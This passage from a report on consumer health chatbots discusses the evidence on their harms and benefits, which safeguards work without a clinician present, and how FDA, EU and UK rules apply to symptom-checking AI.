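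That is a serious error, but only surgical staff would ask the question. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* adds that ECRI tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health. ECRI bases its ranking on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests. The top position is therefore an expert judgment about what deserves attention and doesn't mean that chatbots have hurt more people than the hazards below them. ECRI also says chatbots can provide "valuable assistance".

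In March, ECRI ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first on a separate list of patient safety concerns (ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*). The failure to recognise and report harm ranked fifth.

ECRI has since tried to collect better data by surveying 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality and safety (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure. About 9%, or 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

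These are percentages of hospital leaders, so they can't show how often AI makes mistakes or how many patients it affects. Also, the most common tools in the survey were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. In August ECRI expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors and asked clinicians and health systems to send in cases. A patient's mistake with a chatbot at home will probably reach the network only if a clinician hears about it.

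### People who were helped

The diary study contains several accounts of benefit. One woman asked Doubao and DeepSeek about her inflamed ear, and both stressed that it could be serious and recommended an ear examination. She immediately decided to go to the hospital. She wrote this down within days, so her account is more reliable than one given years later. But she was already expecting to see doctors that month, so she might have gone anyway. In her first entry she had also complained that a chatbot made her condition sound "so serious", so the same warning may have both frightened her and got her to a doctor.

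In OpenAI's story of the mother in Indiana, it is also impossible to say how much time ChatGPT's warning saved. Even without it, her sudden loss of vision might have worried the family enough to take her to hospital an hour later.

Rare diseases should produce some of the clearest cases of benefit, because a family that gets a diagnosis usually has years of dated letters and a test that confirms it. Someone would still have to check whether the chatbot named the disease before any doctor considered it, and how many other diseases it suggested. The records of the 113 patients in the RaDaR study had the dates for this comparison, but the study ran the model on old notes, and no family used it.

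Chatbots may help most where there is no doctor to ask. "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it," the physician Robert Wachter told Perrone (2026) in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*. In China, patients often have to choose a specialist themselves, and 14 of the 25 in the diary study used a chatbot to choose a hospital or department. One woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy asked a chatbot every day which symptoms were normal, and wrote that the answers had prevented delays. ECRI is more concerned where doctors are lacking, because people without one are more likely to use a chatbot as a substitute. Both views are reasonable, since these people would gain the most from good advice but are also the least likely to have bad advice corrected.

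The diary study probably overstates how much ordinary patients rely on chatbots. Of the 587 entries, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. But the researchers paid patients $1.50 per entry and nothing for days when they consulted nobody, which rewarded them for consulting a chatbot. The patients were also mostly women in their twenties with degrees, and all had used chatbots before.

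### What a rate would need

The bromide case shows how a chemically reasonable answer can become dangerous if someone applies it to food. A case report can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm.

To calculate a rate of harm or benefit, researchers need to know how many people consulted a chatbot and what happened to them. They also need an estimate of what would have happened without the chatbot to measure its effect. Han's team had 548 admissions, 36 deaths, and an imperfect baseline from the 13 months before the software was introduced.

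Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a new symptom. These invented figures show how many get care too late:

| | Late care with the chatbot | No late care with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Would have had late care without it | 700 | 500 |
| Would not have had late care without it | 300 | 998,500 |

The chatbot delayed care for 300 people and prevented a delay for 500, so it did more good than harm. But any of the 1,000 people who used it and got care too late could become a case report, even though the chatbot made no difference to the timing for 700 of them. Stories of benefit have the same problem. Many of the 998,500 people in the bottom right might sincerely believe the chatbot helped them get care in time.

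A randomised trial of this size would find about 1,000 delays in the chatbot group and 1,200 in an equally large control group. It would show the net benefit of 200 fewer delays, but not which people the chatbot had helped or harmed. The models' measured error rates can't replace such a trial, because a wrong answer may have no effect if the user ignores it.

The number of reported cases is also hard to interpret because so many people use chatbots. About 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If it seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be about 300 people a week, enough for a large number of case reports. The rate of harm would still be very low, and ChatGPT might have helped many more people than it harmed.

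### In the consulting room

Consultations are one place where doctors could learn about both kinds of case. In the diary study, 18 of the 25 patients said that a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms accurately. Chatbots also reminded patients to bring test results and note changes in a wound. One patient arrived for dental treatment with questions about the material for a crown, chewing afterwards and discolouration. Such preparation could help in hospitals where appointments last only a few minutes.

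It is hard to tell a well-prepared patient from one whom the chatbot has convinced. The woman with the inflamed ear learned from a chatbot that a middle-ear infection typically causes discharge and buzzing or muffled sounds, and began to suspect she had one. Her doctor asked whether she was sure about a popping sound she had reported, and when she said yes, he examined her again and confirmed the infection. The chatbot may have helped her mention a symptom that mattered. But the second examination protected her against a mistaken diagnosis, because if the chatbot had suggested the wrong disease, she might have emphasised the wrong symptoms just as confidently.

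Some patients used chatbots to question their treatment. A doctor recommended light and ozone therapy to one woman with vaginitis, and her chatbot advised stopping after one seven-day round because more could damage the tissue. She discussed this with the doctor, who agreed that stopping then was an option. Others asked a chatbot to check a diagnosis they already had, and trusted the doctor more if it agreed. That agreement means little if the chatbot was repeating a diagnosis in the patient's question. The researchers didn't interview the doctors, so there is no evidence on whether the doctors found these consultations better or just longer.

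Doctors can account for a chatbot's influence only if they know about it. In 2023 a Yale neurologist said at least two patients had told him they used ChatGPT to look into symptoms or drug side effects (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Can Diagnose Medical Conditions at Home. How Good Are They?*). He couldn't count any patients who had used it without telling him.

The man with bromide poisoning didn't mention ChatGPT at first either. He initially said he took no medications or supplements, and his doctors identified bromide as the likely cause by testing his blood and consulting poison control specialists. He told them about the salt substitute and ChatGPT only as he recovered. If he hadn't, they could still have treated the poisoning, but nobody would have connected it with a chatbot.

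## Which safeguards still work when no clinician is present?

Safeguards carry over best to home use when people only have to look at something, answer questions or phone someone, but they carry over badly when people have to judge medical evidence. US law reflects this problem by exempting some diagnostic software from device rules only if a health professional can check the advice. American regulators haven't settled how that condition applies to chatbots, and researchers have tested few safeguards of any kind with patients.

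### Forming a view first

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the software's can compare the two. So far, committing first has made little difference to accuracy in either Everett's trial or Xu's skin experiments.

Parents often have no diagnosis to commit to. Those who do may cling to it, as most people did in Levine and Mehrotra's study of web search, and typing it into a chatbot can influence the answer. It probably makes more sense for parents to write down what they have seen, such as how many days the fever has lasted, whether the child is drinking, and what has changed since yesterday. This takes no medical knowledge, but we can only guess whether it leads to better decisions.

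### Confidence cues

A confidence cue tells the user how far to trust an answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial published by Qazi's group in June 2026, tested two cues together. The 72 physicians, all with training in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

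One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a percentage rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the scores of three LLMs from different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on each was about 15 points. Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points overall in the group's earlier trial, so the cues may recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different models.

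The study's design probably favoured the traffic light, though. The researchers inserted the errors, so the three rating models may well have been able to produce the right answer and therefore scored the recommendation low. When ChatGPT itself gets a hard case wrong, the other models are more likely to make the same mistake, and the light may be green. Averaging can also hide a single low score, since scores of 90, 90 and 30 give the same result as three scores of 70.

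No lay users took part. A parent can read a red light as easily as a doctor can, but the doctor can then work through the case herself, while the parent has to find somebody to ask. The benchmark note could mislead a parent, because researchers usually run benchmarks on complete cases, and GPT-4o did much worse in conversations with users in the Oxford trial.

In Xu's experiment, some lay participants saw a simpler cue, the image model's confidence score, alongside its diagnosis. Wrong advice still made them much less accurate. The experiment had no group that saw the diagnosis without the score, so the score may have helped a little.

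### A second model's opinion

Anyone can improvise a cue by asking another chatbot. How much the second answer is worth depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer:

| | Errors are independent | Models share 15 of their 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
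| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 83% |

Agreement between models is good evidence when their errors are independent, but it adds almost nothing to the 80% that one model achieves alone when their errors are mostly shared. Even then, the user will probably feel much surer.

Models sometimes make the same errors, as the six that Fraile Navarro tested did on the asthma case without measurements. A different kind of program may give a better second opinion than another model, since DXplain listed the right diagnosis for several cases that GPT-4 missed.

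Two chatbots also make the same mistake if they get the same incomplete description. A parent who never mentions the child's cracked lips could ask five chatbots and get five lists of diagnoses that all leave out Kawasaki disease. The second chatbot shouldn't get the first one's answer, since GPT-4 tended to repeat diagnoses it had been given. If the two answers differ on urgency, a parent can't tell which is right but can treat the difference as a reason to call a doctor.

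### Questions, warnings and links

Software that asks for missing information has the best evidence with lay users. That evidence comes from Google's study of Fitbit users, which measured the chatbot's lists and not people's decisions. The software determines what to ask, so the user only has to look and answer.

Doctors respond better to warnings when there are fewer of them and each gives a reason specific to the patient. Graded warnings, which separate "go now" from "see someone this week", should suit patients too because following them takes no expertise, although the evidence comes from professionals.

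American policy on wellness products, by contrast, limits what a warning can explain. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes revised guidance from January on products such as fitness watches. A watch sold for wellness may suggest that a professional's evaluation could help, but may not call the reading abnormal. The two lawyers expect this to confuse people, and the research on alerts suggests they are right, because a warning without a reason is easy to dismiss.

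Links to sources depend more on the user's expertise than any other safeguard here does. Lay users can check the linked page but often can't judge the evidence on it. Even the doctors in Chanda's trial often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

The software can also write its output as questions for a doctor, such as "Could this be Kawasaki disease?" A wrong suggestion then takes up a minute of the appointment instead of leading straight to a decision. Most of the Chinese patients in the diary study thought that chatbots had helped them describe their symptoms, but nobody compared their diagnoses with those of patients who came unprepared. Patients need no expertise to use this safeguard, but they still need a doctor, and it doesn't suit anything that can't wait for an appointment.

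### A feverish child and a cited report

Suppose a research agent has written its report for the parent of the feverish four-year-old. The report names a virus as the most likely cause, mentions scarlet fever and Kawasaki disease, and advises seeing a doctor "if the fever persists". It cites a dozen pages.

| Safeguard | What the parent can do unaided | What still takes a clinician |
|---|---|---|
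| Own view first | Write down the symptoms and how long each has lasted | Turning them into a diagnosis |
| Confidence cue | Treat a low rating as a reason to call someone | Finding out what is wrong with the answer |
| Graded warning | Act within the time it gives | Judging whether that time is right |
| Questions from the software | Check the lips, hands and neck | Examining the heart with ultrasound |
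| Links | Open the page and look for the claim | Judging whether the evidence fits this child |
| Second model | Compare the advice on urgency | Noticing what both models missed |
| Questions for a doctor | Bring them to the appointment | Answering them |

The most useful link to open is the one supporting the advice on urgency, because that advice determines what the parent does next. Suppose it leads to a hospital page that recommends seeing a doctor if a fever lasts five days. The parent can see without training that the child has already had a fever for five days, so "if the fever persists" means today. But if the link led to a study in which most children with fever and a rash recovered untreated, the parent couldn't easily tell whether those children resembled this one.

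None of these checks can show that it is safe to stay at home. Every link may work and two chatbots may both suggest a virus when the child has Kawasaki disease. A sensible rule is therefore to treat the checks as possible reasons to seek care sooner, but never as reasons to delay it. This will cause some unnecessary visits, though calling a nurse line first could prevent many of them. In this case, the parent should have a clinician assess the child that day.

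### What US law exempts

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether a program is a device depends on its intended use. For example, the FDA says an app that switches on a light is a device if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the maker sells it as a general light.

Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

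- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

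FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list counted as a device. FDA now won't enforce device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that gives a doctor a differential diagnosis, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

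Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. FDA also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper. The claim is plausible, but the medical experiments described earlier provide little support for it.

The exemption assumes that a professional who can review the advice will catch most of its mistakes. Qazi's first trial makes that assumption look doubtful, even for doctors trained in AI.

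### Where consumer products fit

The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations of this kind to patients or caregivers, which FDA considers a device. Software that is exempt when it shows a list of diagnoses to a doctor can therefore be a device when it shows the same list to a parent.

FDA doesn't enforce the rules against every device, however. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) covers many consumer products:

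| Product | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Checklist of common symptoms that returns possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional | May be a device, but FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| Questionnaire that recommends a type of health care facility | May be a device, but FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| Software that helps patients ask their doctor suitable questions | Not a device |
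| General-purpose product with no intended medical use | Not a device |
| Chatbot that discusses a person's own symptoms in free conversation | No specific policy |

Questions for a patient to ask a doctor are among the safer kinds of output, and also among the least regulated. The regulatory position of simple symptom checkers is fairly clear too. A chatbot could produce the same list of conditions as a checklist, but it can also interpret test results, recommend treatment and change its advice as the conversation goes on.

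The January guidance didn't settle this. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance announced no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. FDA planned to update its policy on device software by the end of September, but that month its website still listed the 2022 version as final.

OpenAI tries to define ChatGPT Health's intended use by stating that it isn't for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students and published by the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this isn't enough, because FDA can also consider how people use a product and whether its design prevents misuse. The regulation that FDA quotes gives this argument some support, since a maker's intent can be evident from the circumstances in which it knowingly offers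 a product for a use it doesn't advertise.

OpenAI has also published a story in which ChatGPT warned a family about a possible stroke, which makes the disclaimer less convincing. A general chatbot with no health marketing is a harder case, since it looks more like FDA's general-purpose products. Even if FDA decided that ChatGPT Health was a device, it could choose not to enforce the rules, as it does with symptom checklists.

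### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA took a first step towards a policy on medical devices that use generative AI by publishing a discussion paper. The paper proposes assessing risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs or takes an action, and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information.

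Several of FDA's ideas fit the evidence on lay users. The agency suggests that software for patients may be riskier because patients may not recognise a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make advice less directive. Telling every user to go to the emergency department would count as harm, so a company couldn't get a good safety score that way.

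Under the proposal, a company would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on skills such as asking follow-up questions and recognising emergencies. It would then confirm the results in one of five ways, ranging from a review of past patient records to a prospective study. One intermediate option, using trained actors as patients, would show whether the chatbot asks good questions. It couldn't reliably show whether real patients would understand and follow the chatbot's answers, the step where much of the accuracy disappeared in the Oxford trial.

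FDA's discussion paper changes no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it also leaves open which software counts as a device and whether research agents that plan and search on their own need extra oversight. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that FDA had received hundreds.

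### Europe and Britain

At the start of 2026, neither the EU nor Great Britain had an equivalent of the American exemption. In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, whether a doctor or a patient uses it. If it provides information for diagnostic decisions, an independent body generally has to assess it before it can be sold. Great Britain still used rules based on older EU law, which put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and let makers certify it themselves.

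In both places, a product's intended purpose depends largely on its maker's labelling, instructions and marketing. A chatbot sold as a general assistant may therefore fall outside the device rules even if millions of people ask it about symptoms.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

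### Who has to report harm

American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices don't, and patients can report voluntarily. In the EU, makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death. Great Britain introduced similar deadlines in June 2025.

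All of these duties apply to medical devices. If a chatbot isn't one, they don't require anyone to report that its advice hurt someone. FDA also currently chooses not to apply its requirements to certain symptom checklists. A case like that of the man with bromide poisoning may therefore become known only if the patient's doctors decide to write about it.

There is little agreement on whether to change this. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices after sale, patients wanted stronger reporting, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, according to Healthcare Dive. Device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules.

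### Should the rules be stricter?

The case for stricter rules is that the reason for the exemption disappears when lay people use the software. Congress exempted software whose advice a professional can check, and a parent usually can't check it. People with little money also have a strong incentive to believe a chatbot that tells them nothing is wrong, because believing it saves them the cost of a visit, according to the Petrie-Flom Center piece.

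This is a good argument for keeping patients outside the exemption, which already excludes them. The disagreement is over how strictly FDA should enforce the device rules and how much evidence it should demand.

The case against strict rules is that they would take help away from people who have no doctor. Companies might withdraw a product or make it refuse questions about symptoms, leaving some users with only a search engine or nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, though it also accepts that rules could be either too strict or too lax. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, which would bear the cost of strict rules, but the concern is reasonable.

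The strength of this objection depends on whether chatbots help people without a doctor. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot chose the right care no more often than people using their usual sources, so losing those 2024 chatbots would not have made their choices of care much worse. Losing a newer chatbot that asks good questions might do more harm.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours the idea, because a pre-launch study covers only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. Frequent retesting would suit chatbots that change every few months. But the proposed monitoring consists mainly of repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. These methods can detect when a chatbot's answers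 get worse, but they can't detect when a parent reads a good answer and stays at home anyway.
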